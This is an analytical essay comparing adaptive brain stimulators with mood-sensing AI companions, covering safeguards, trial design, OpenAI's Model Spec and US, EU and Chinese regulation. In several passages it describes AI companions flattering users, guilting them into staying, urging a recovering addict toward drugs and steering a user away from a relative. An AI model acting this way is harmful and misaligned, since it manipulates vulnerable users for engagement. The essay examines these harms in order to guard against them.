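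This objection seems right about a companion that only talks, but it is weaker when the companion adapts to the user. A book is the same for every reader, so reviewers can warn people about it, and it doesn't change when a reader gets bored. Friends adapt, but they also get tired, disagree, need things in return and want to go home. A developer can train a companion on the reactions of millions of people and remove all of those limits because users dislike them. Most people would want some rules for a closer human equivalent, a paid companion who earns more the longer they stay and has notes on what worked with every previous client.

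So the case for safeguards depends on how strongly a system optimizes, not on whether it uses words or electrical current. A companion that estimates mood and learns which replies raise the estimate needs most of the safeguards, while one with a fixed manner needs few.

### Limits and target ranges

Caps on a stimulator's current limit the harm a false reading can cause. A companion could have similar caps on how often and how late at night it writes first, and on how long a session lasts. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* mentions a mild version that OpenAI uses, gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions.

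The number of words a companion produces, though, is a poor measure of how strongly they affect the user. One sentence encouraging someone to stop their medication can do more harm than a thousand friendly ones. A developer can ban only the tactics it knows about. Users may also reach a strict daily limit at the worst time. The UCSF patient usually used up her bursts by evening, and a companion that had reached its limit by then would not respond to a user in distress at two in the morning.

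Kirk and colleagues' steering vector for relationship-seeking is the closest equivalent to a stimulator's amplitude setting. A developer could cap the vector's strength, but would have to base the cap on measured outcomes, because moderate settings produced the most attachment.

Bose proposes a stricter rule for wearables that stimulate the brain. The strength of the current is set by hand at the start of a session, and software must never adjust it in response to the brain signal. Applied to implants, this would ban adaptive DBS, which seems excessive when clinicians can set limits they have tested. The rule suits companions better. Users could choose how warm a companion is, and the system could adapt its topics and explanations but not its warmth.

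A target range removes the incentive to keep raising a signal. A companion with such a range could offer comfort when its estimate of the user's mood is very low and otherwise not try to raise it. In the previous section's invented example, training on approval cut the share of users who were later glad of the advice from 35% to 20%. If the reward had stopped growing at 70% approval, where the model started, training would not have changed the model and the share would have stayed at 35%. It would not have risen to 50%, the figure for the questioning reply, because capping the reward for approval adds no reward for giving that reply.

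A suitable range is hard to choose for a companion. A clinician can set beta thresholds by examining the patient, but no examination shows how happy a person ought to be. Someone whose mother has just died should probably have low scores for weeks, and a companion that treated those scores as errors would try to talk them out of their grief. A range can also backfire when the signal is time spent with the companion. A target of 20 to 40 minutes a day could lead it to pester someone who was content with five, so only an upper limit makes sense here.

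### Outside measures and outside observers

ADAPT-PD judged success by patients' diaries rather than beta power. A companion's developer can likewise ask users about their loneliness, sleep and time with other people, and keep the answers out of training. Someone other than the companion should ask these questions, since users may not want to tell it that it is making them unhappy.

This safeguard weakens when developers use the measures to choose which version to release. A company that tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best loneliness scores is optimizing those scores, though more slowly than if it trained the model on them. To limit this, an outside group could keep some of the measures secret and tell the company only whether a version passed.

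Tests of a model's conduct are no substitute for tracking how its users fare. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a set of scenarios that the company released to check whether its models behave as it intends. A model could pass every scenario and still leave some heavy users lonelier, because the scenarios test only its replies.

Relatives are another independent source of information, as they were for the Brisbane patients. A companion user could nominate someone to answer a few questions each month about the user's sleep, spending, temper and social life. That person would not need to see any conversations, because the Brisbane spouses noticed their partners' behavior without relying on the device's recordings.

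A questionnaire for someone the user nominates carries over less well than it might seem. Some people use companions because they have no one close to them, so they have nobody to nominate. A controlling partner could use the questionnaire for surveillance, and a jealous one might blame the companion for problems it didn't cause. Participation would have to be voluntary and easy to end, and a bad report should lead to a conversation with the user, not an automatic change to the companion. For people with no one to nominate, an occasional call from a trained person might work, though it would cost far more than a questionnaire.

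### Periods without the system

Sham periods let doctors see how a patient does without current, although some patients need stimulation so badly that a long break would be cruel. Similarly, someone who uses an AI companion could take a planned break of a few weeks, or use a version that does not adapt during that time.

Comparing how someone feels during the break with how they felt before they started using the companion is more informative than comparing it with how they felt while using it. Feeling worse without the companion does not by itself show harmful dependence, since people also see worse without their glasses. Someone who stays better than before has gained something lasting, while someone who returns to where they began had a benefit that lasted while they used it. Someone who ends up worse than before may have lost an ability or a friendship in the meantime, or may have had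 a bad month, which is why a group trial is more reliable than one person's break. The first few days are a poor time to measure, because missing the companion is normal then.

A break can be dangerous for a user who relies on the companion to get through suicidal nights, so that user's break should be gradual and begin only after another source of support is in place. Breaks also conflict with the company's interests, because some users will find they don't want to return.

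### Override and changes of target

Closing an app is even easier than switching off a stimulator. A more useful control would let users stop the adaptation while keeping the companion, and let them see and correct the system's estimates of their mood. This control should be a button rather than a request in the chat, because a companion can respond to a request by trying to talk the user out of it.

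An override leaves control with the person whose judgement the system affects. Portenoy's patient begged for limits on her stimulator and then demanded it back. One solution is to let users turn a companion's warmth down immediately but make them wait, say, a day to turn it up.

Consent to a new target is harder to arrange for companions than for stimulators. A neurologist can discuss new thresholds with one patient, whereas a developer can change a companion for millions of people on the same day. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records an update of 29 October 2026 that made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. The change was probably good for users, but someone attached to the old manner might have wanted to be consulted first.

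A workable rule would require users' consent when a developer gives the system a new goal, for instance by switching a companion from calming people to keeping them subscribed. Notice would be enough when the developer removes a harmful behaviour. Requiring consent for every change would not work, because continued training alters a model in ways that nobody could list for a user, and a user who enjoys flattery might refuse an update that removes it.

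Retiring a model is an extreme case because it amounts to an unplanned withdrawal for the user. According to Releasebot, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days before retiring o3. This notice at least gives an attached user time to taper off.

### A companion trial with three arms

PReSiDio is designed to separate the benefit of current from the benefit of timing it by a biomarker. A companion trial could do the same for warmth and adaptation, and would be much easier to run because nobody needs surgery. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of three chatbots built on the same language model:

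- a mood-adaptive companion, which estimates the user's mood and adjusts its tone and timing to improve the estimate
- an equally warm companion that does not adapt to mood
- a neutral assistant, which is polite and helpful but not warm

The second chatbot can't ignore a message about a death in the family, so "does not adapt" has to mean that it neither keeps a mood score nor tries to change one. It should also start conversations as often as the adaptive version. Before the trial, judges who don't know which system wrote which reply could check that both systems' replies are equally warm.

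A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations:

*n* = 16 / *d*²

Detecting a small difference of 0.2 requires 16 / 0.04 = 400 people per arm. If one in five drops out, the three arms need 500 people each at the start, or 1,500 in total. That total is less than half the number in Kirk and colleagues' trials.

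Participants would use their chatbot for eight weeks and then go without it for four. Independent researchers would measure loneliness, symptoms of depression and time spent with other people at the start, at week 8 and at week 12, with the week 12 results as the main outcome. The system would record time spent with the chatbot, but more use would not count as success.

Let *A*, *F* and *N* be the average well-being scores with the adaptive, warm but non-adaptive, and neutral chatbots, with higher scores better. The total effect splits in two, as it does in PReSiDio:

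*A* − *N* = (*A* − *F*) + (*F* − *N*)

*F* − *N* measures the effect of warmth, and *A* − *F* measures what adapting to mood adds. A company might well prefer to advertise *A* − *N*, which combines the two effects and so cannot show whether the sensing helped. The table gives invented results on a 100-point scale.

| | Start | Week 8, still in use | Week 12, after four weeks without |
|---|---|---|---|
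| Mood-adaptive (*A*) | 50 | 60 | 49 |
| Warm, non-adaptive (*F*) | 50 | 57 | 54 |
| Neutral (*N*) | 50 | 52 | 51 |

At week 8, the adaptive companion leads the neutral one by 8 points, 3 from adaptation and 5 from warmth. At week 12 it trails by 2, because warmth still adds 3 points but adaptation now subtracts 5. Anyone relying on a trial that ended at week 8 would have recommended the version that left people worst off at week 12.

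Real results could look quite different. If *A* and *F* were nearly equal at both times, the companion would be collecting mood data for no benefit. If *A* still led at week 12, the adaptive companion would have given people a lasting benefit, perhaps the confidence to see friends.

Some participants would turn to another chatbot during the four weeks. Researchers should count them in each arm, because difficulty keeping to the break is a sign of reliance. They should also keep these people in the analysis, since excluding them would remove the most attached users. The trial would need a fourth group without a chatbot to test whether any of the chatbots is better than none. A twelve-week trial would also provide little evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion for three years.

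### Fiduciary AI

A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, has a legal duty to act in another person's interest, because that person depends on the fiduciary's work and can't easily check it. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose fiduciary duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality for brain foundation models, which are AI models that learn general patterns from large collections of brain recordings and can then take on many tasks. A system built on such a model might influence a choice within milliseconds, before the person was aware of making it. Developers would build the duties into the system through training and a "guardian model". Legislation, oversight bodies and changes in corporate governance would support these duties.

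The argument partly applies to companions. Users can read every reply, but they can't see the mood estimate behind it or what the developer trained the model to maximize. Loyalty would also address the conflict of interest that sets a companion company apart from a doctor. A loyal companion could not use guilt to delay a user's goodbye. Confidentiality would protect users less, because Wei and colleagues' chatbot used people's heart rates to persuade them without needing to reveal the data to anyone.

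But a duty of loyalty doesn't define what is in a person's interest. Denys may have been entirely loyal to the woman whose happy setting he switched off. A model that supervises another for loyalty needs some measure of the user's interest, which is again a proxy. The duty is therefore easiest to apply as a list of prohibitions and much harder to turn into a target for a system to maximize.

### Slow-Fast pacing

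Nagarajan proposes to prevent neuroadaptive overfitting by changing how readily a brain-computer interface acts. A supervisory "gate" picks one of three modes:

mode = *π*(evidence, uncertainty, stakes, user's state, goals)

Here *π* is the rule the system uses to choose its response. When the evidence is clear and the stakes are low, the system helps right away. When uncertainty is moderate, it offers alternatives or asks for a quick confirmation. When the uncertainty or the stakes are high, it slows down, which may mean asking for explicit confirmation, doing nothing, or handing control back to the user or a clinician. For closed-loop stimulation, Nagarajan adds cautious updates and safe default settings.

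A companion could suggest a recipe in fast mode and switch to slow mode when a user wants to resign by email at midnight. Wearables detect emotion poorly, so a companion that relied on one should stay in guarded mode most of the time and ask whether the user is upset before acting on a guess. Nagarajan suggests measuring the burden of confirmations as well as the harm they prevent, and doesn't treat slowness as good in itself.

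The gate depends on accurate estimates. A model rewarded for approval may learn to rate risky requests as low-stakes, because asking questions annoys people. A separate model, trained without that reward, should therefore rate the stakes. Somebody also has to define the goals. A patient and doctor can do this together in a clinic, but many companion users have never stated any goals. Slow-Fast pacing still needs testing, and Nagarajan suggests comparing it with fixed assistance and with assistance that only maximizes performance.

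### Cues without rewards

Bose sets four criteria for a meditation wearable that would avoid teaching users to chase a score:

- It tracks one measurable event, the moment the mind starts to wander.
- It gives a neutral cue when this happens, and never a reward for appearing calm.
- It detects wandering from half-second stretches of EEG alone, because heart rate and breathing change too slowly.
- It succeeds only if users notice distraction sooner without it.

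The plan starts with two weeks of recording without cues. Six weeks of training follow, with one cue-free session a week, and then two weeks without the device.

Silence can be a reward, so Bose isn't quite right that users have no shortcut to learn if the device offers no reward. Someone who finds the tone irritating may discover that a certain jaw position keeps it off. The test without the device would reveal this, so the fourth criterion matters more than the second. However, ten weeks of meditation might help users notice distraction sooner with or without a device, so the trial also needs a control group. Bose calls for sham-controlled studies elsewhere in the paper. The final phase also has no EEG and relies on prompts from an app, so its results can be compared with those of the first phase only if both were measured in the same way.

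A companion built on these lines would have no streaks, scores or praise for coming back. It might speak only when it detected something the user had asked to hear about, such as going over the same worry for the third time that evening. That could work well for a coach, but people who want company would find it strange. For them, the safeguard worth keeping is the test of how they do without the companion.

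### OpenAI's rules on agency and care

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the five values include human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

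One example resembles the problem of patients who want different things when stimulation is on and when it is off. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now asks for a chocolate lava cake. Placing the order immediately would ignore the earlier request, and refusing would give it too much weight. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little. This rule is sensible and adds only one sentence to the conversation. It protects the user less when the system has shaped the present wish, because the user still has that wish when answering the question.

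The same report lists other rules that would matter in a companion. The model should keep what a user has said separate from what it has inferred, and should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. It should encourage contact with other people where that fits the user's goals, and should not replace human relationships. If the last rule works, the user will also still have people around who can notice when they change.

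Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone really wants. The model may raise a consequence that the user has overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz finds the updated spec solid overall but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, and so teach little about hard cases. The lava cake example is arguably one of these. A harder example would be a lonely user who says that the companion is the only relationship they want.

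The rules are weaker for companions than they look, for two reasons. First, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. A company that builds a romantic companion on OpenAI's models may therefore be able to turn off the rules it finds inconvenient. Second, OpenAI has retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and its models should now adapt their style to what people prefer. The models still shouldn't assume that users want flattering opinions, but warmth is partly a matter of style, and the style users like best may also be the one that makes them most attached.

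OpenAI stated in March 2026 that it intends to optimize replies for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Few statements from a developer address drift so directly. To act on it, the company has to know which hours of use benefit people, and it can't learn that from a model's replies alone. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can teach behaviour that nobody intended. Outsiders can judge a reply against the Spec, but they would need something like the three-arm trial to find out how the user was doing a month later.

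## What the law asks of stimulators and of companions

Before Medtronic could switch on adaptive stimulation for patients in the United States, it had to convince the FDA that the feature was safe and that it worked. A company whose AI companion calms people can usually release it without showing either. The law treats the two differently mainly because an implant carries physical risks and its maker claims to treat a disease, and much less because of how either system affects a person's mood.

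### From trial to approval

American law regulates a risky new implant at three stages. To test it on people, a sponsor needs the FDA's permission, called an investigational device exemption, along with approval from an ethics board and each participant's informed consent. To sell it, the manufacturer needs premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for a stated use. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused, usually within 30 days.

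Adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease was a software change to a product already on sale. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) explains that Medtronic's Percept stimulators already contained the adaptive feature, switched off, so doctors could turn it on in existing patients without another operation. Medtronic still had to apply for approval, which the FDA granted ten months after receiving the application in April 2024, according to Beudamed's copy of the FDA record, *P960009 S478*. Pharmaceutical Executive reports that the approval was based on the ADAPT-PD trial. By contrast, OpenAI didn't need a regulator's permission for the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

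Approval covers only the stated use, which here is treating some symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Medtronic filed a separate application for dystonia in June 2024, and the agency finished its review in November 2025 (FDA, 2025). A version that regulated mood would also need its own application, with evidence about its effects on mood.

Even so, approval leaves much to the clinician's judgment. The software accepts current limits from 0 to 25.5 milliamps, so a patient's safety depends on the limits the clinician chooses. Patients can pause the adaptive mode, which returns stimulation to a fixed level that the clinician has programmed. People who cannot operate the controls and have nobody to help them should not receive the implant.

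The standard also doesn't require a new treatment to work better than the old one, so ADAPT-PD could support an approval without showing that adaptive stimulation was superior. Review takes time, and patients in Japan could use the feature from May 2020, almost five years before Americans could.

### The wellness exemption

A companion avoids nearly all of this if its maker claims only to improve "general wellness". FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document issued in January, covers products that have only wellness uses and pose a low physical risk. The agency does not intend to examine these products, and it does not enforce premarket review or the reporting of harms for them. A 2016 statute excludes software from device law altogether if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with treating disease.

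The wording of the claim often decides the matter:

| Claim or product | Treatment under the FDA's policy |
|---|---|
| Music software to "soothe and relax" and "manage stress" | Not a device |
| Software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety" | Wellness |
| A product that "helps treat an anxiety disorder" | Outside the exemption |
| A neurostimulator that claims to improve memory | Outside the exemption, because stimulation is not low-risk |

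Wearables can qualify under the FDA's policy even if they estimate bodily values such as heart rate variability and relate them to stress or recovery, as long as they do not offer the results for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA adds that qualifying does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

This is sensible for a music app, whose maker could hardly afford a clinical trial. It works less well for a system that learns how to change its user's mood, because two companies could run the same controller and face different rules if they advertised it differently. The policy may also discourage useful warnings. A wellness product can tell a user that seeing a professional could help, but the notice must not name a condition or call the reading abnormal. A companion that detected signs of hypomania would therefore have to be vague about them or risk losing its exemption.

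### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some systems and puts extra duties on others it classes as high-risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* summarizes two bans that are relevant to companions regardless of what physiological data they read. The first covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially influence behaviour and cause significant harm. The second covers the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

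The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices cover techniques that distort someone's behaviour, whether that is their objective or only their effect. This matters for companions because training can produce manipulative replies that nobody planned. But the harm must still be significant. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take drugs, and the harm would have a good chance of meeting that condition if the user were real. If a companion keeps someone talking for another five minutes by making them feel guilty for saying goodbye, the harm is probably too small. Loneliness is also missing from the list of vulnerabilities, although a lonely user may be easier to exploit than most.

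Other parts of the Act depend on the kind of data a system uses. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice, a face or a heartbeat. A companion that estimates sadness from a user's typed messages falls outside this definition. That leaves a large gap, since Williams and colleagues' models learned from text alone which users they could manipulate.

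Article 5 of the Act bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude general well-being from this exception, so an employer could not use such a system to detect burnout or depression. EarStreAM, the earpiece that writes meditations for stressed office workers, would therefore be hard to sell to European employers.

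Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives the example of a smartwatch that monitors mood, even if only the wearer sees the results. Another example is software that detects anger in a customer's voice, which a call centre could use on customers but not on its own staff. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions. Under the draft, language-based companions are not high-risk in general, but one that reads emotion from voice or video calls could be.

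High-risk systems must meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition. Systems already on the market before that date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which gives companies a reason to launch early. The bans on manipulation and on emotion recognition at work have applied since February 2025, and the new regulation leaves them in place. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission expects to adopt the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026. Regulators will use these non-binding guidelines as a starting point.

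Anyone who operates a legal emotion recognition system must tell people about it by the time they are first exposed to it, with an exception for law enforcement. This duty is part of the AI Act's transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Commission adds that giving notice does not make an unlawful use lawful. It also says the Act does not require the notice to explain why the system is running, although data protection law may.

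Notice is a modest protection, since disclosure did not clearly weaken the effect of Wei and colleagues' pulse-reading chatbot on people's opinions.

### Companion laws in America and China

New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is not human. California requires such reminders, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. Starting in July 2027, companies must also report to California each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

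These laws address the worst harms but place few limits on what companies' systems may optimize. An earlier version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a companion, but legislators removed that provision. Under either law, a company can still train its companion to maximize the time users spend with it.

China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like interactive AI. The draft would forbid companies to make addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social relationships a design goal. It would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave. The exit requirement would rule out the pleas to stay that De Freitas and colleagues documented when users said goodbye. Companies would also have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene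 when either became extreme.

That last duty in the Chinese draft is in tension with the European approach, because it requires companies to gather information that the EU partly restricts. A company can't notice that a user has become dependent without monitoring them, and the better it monitors them, the more it learns about how to influence them. One compromise would be to let companies use this information to detect harm but not to train their AI systems.

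### Neural data and UNESCO

Several American states protect data collected from the nervous system. Colorado and California amended their privacy laws in 2024, Montana followed in 2025, and Connecticut's amendment took effect in July 2026. California's definition includes measurements of the central and peripheral nervous systems but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, while Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system. These laws would usually cover a meditation headband that records an EEG but probably not a watch that estimates stress from the pulse, even if the makers of both wanted to know the same thing about the user.

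The Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025, is broader. It extends to other bodily data when someone uses them to infer mental states. It advises against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity and calls for better regulation of products that may influence behaviour or foster addiction. It is not binding, so it will protect users only where governments write it into their own laws.

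The table sorts the rules by the part of the loop that each mainly governs.

| Rule | Signal, target or effect | Date |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approval of implants | Effect on the patient, for a stated use | Adaptive DBS approved February 2025 |
| FDA wellness policy | Target, as the company advertises it | Guidance of January 2026 |
| EU bans on manipulation and exploitation | Effect | Since February 2025 |
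| EU ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | Signal | Since February 2025 |
| EU notice of emotion recognition | Signal | Since August 2026 |
| EU high-risk duties | Signal decides who is covered, and the duties include risks to the user | From December 2027 |
| New York and California companion laws | Effect, mainly in a crisis | Since November 2025 and January 2026 |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Target and effect | Draft of December 2025 |
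| State neural-data laws | Signal | 2024 to 2026 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Signal and effect | Adopted November 2025, not binding |

### Whether a device can wrong a mind

These rules mostly place duties on companies and clinicians, but a device that changes its own behaviour may do something to a patient that no person chose. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) ask whether the device could then infringe the patient's mental rights, such as the right to mental integrity or to freedom of thought. They count a significant change in someone's mental states as mental interference if it is caused by physically altering the brain. Such interference would normally infringe a right if the person had not consented.

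Tesink and colleagues imagine a patient, X, who agrees to a self-learning implant for depression. She knows that it will adjust her stimulation and that it is meant to act on the serotonin system, as her antidepressants did. Months later the device detects the start of a depressive episode and begins to stimulate her dopamine reward circuitry instead. The episode passes, but she becomes euphoric and impulsive and loses some of her self-control. Tesink and colleagues compare the device to a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst and also performs a second, non-urgent procedure. In their view, X's consent to an adaptive device did not cover every change it might make.

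The device itself could infringe her rights only if it were a moral agent. Lightning can trigger a seizure, but it doesn't infringe anyone's rights because it isn't a moral agent. Tesink and colleagues assume a minimal kind of moral agency, which requires only that a system act autonomously, interact with its surroundings and adapt. Many philosophers would also require consciousness, and Tesink and colleagues accept that the debate is far from settled.

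The device would also have to be a separate agent from X, because people ordinarily hold rights against others. There are three ways to see the relationship:

- If X and the device are two agents, the device can infringe her rights much as another person could.
- If the device has become part of her agency, the euphoria is no more an infringement than an unwanted memory.
- If they form a hybrid that sometimes acts as one agent and sometimes as two, the answer depends on which was happening at the time.

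Oddly, the one-agent view implies that X's claim against the device weakens as it supplies more of her motives, because the case for treating it as part of her grows stronger. A device that made her euphoric all day might then threaten her rights less than one that did so once a month. Tesink and colleagues acknowledge that rights could leave some people under-protected, and suggest that other safeguards may have to protect them instead.

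The doctor and the designer may also have infringed X's rights. Tesink and colleagues doubt this, because neither controls or foresees each decision the device makes. But they do control which circuits the device can reach and how strongly it can stimulate them. If X consented only to stimulation of her serotonin system, and they let a learning algorithm act on her reward system as well, they have arguably wronged her whether or not the device is an agent. Tesink and colleagues object that a device that had to consult a doctor first might act too late to stop a seizure. A fixed limit wouldn't cause this delay, and clinicians already set one for adaptive DBS.

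Whether the device is a separate agent could still affect how to judge a doctor who learns of the problem and does nothing. If the device is a separate agent infringing X's rights, the doctor may be complicit in that wrong. If it is part of X, the doctor has no other wrongdoer to be complicit with but may still be negligent.

A companion is plainly separate from its user, so the one-agent view is a weak defence for it. But it may fall outside the usual idea of mental interference because it does not act on the brain directly. Tesink and colleagues quote a broader definition from Shaw that covers intentional interference "through non-rational means". That could include making a user feel guilty for leaving, provided somebody intended it. The EU's ban on manipulation avoids the problem of agency by holding companies responsible for the systems they sell or use.

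### A companion that keeps its user calm

Suppose an adult at home uses an AI companion that reads their pulse from a watch. When their pulse rises while they are sitting still, a model infers that they are stressed, and the companion softens its tone or changes the subject until the pulse returns to a target. The company that sells the companion advertises it as a way to "stay calm".

In the United States, the companion would probably qualify as a wellness product, so the company could release it without a trial and would not have to report harms to the FDA. New York and California would require a crisis procedure, and New York would also require the reminders every three hours. The neural-data laws would probably not apply, but general privacy laws may protect the pulse data as health information.

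In the EU, the companion closely resembles the Commission's example of a smartwatch that monitors mood. The company must already tell users about the emotion recognition and comply with data protection law and the ban on manipulation. The high-risk duties begin in December 2027, but they will not apply to a product put on the market before then unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The company could argue that stress is a physical state, like fatigue, rather than an emotion, but that argument would be difficult to make if it promises users calm.

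China's draft rules would require the company to watch for dependence and let users leave easily. UNESCO's recommendation would support similar protections but would not enforce them.

Small changes to the product would alter the result:

| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The company claims that it treats panic disorder | It loses the FDA's wellness exemption |
| It adds electrical nerve stimulation | It loses the exemption, whatever the company claims |
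| A European employer uses it to monitor its staff | The ban on emotion recognition at work probably applies |
| It estimates stress only from typed words | The EU's emotion recognition rules no longer apply |
| It lowers the pulse without inferring any emotion | The company has a better argument that those rules do not apply |

The last change is the strangest, because it would turn the companion into a purer physiological loop and might leave it with fewer duties.

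Suppose a user's pulse rises whenever they talk about a difficult sister, and the companion learns to steer them away from the subject. The user's heart rate stays near its target, but after a few months they stop calling her. The New York and California companion laws do not require the company to find out that this has happened. The Chinese draft forbids replacing social relationships as a design goal, but that was not the goal here. The EU's ban on manipulation comes closest to applying because it covers effects as well as aims, but a regulator would have to show that changing the subject was manipulative and that losing touch with a sister was a significant harm.
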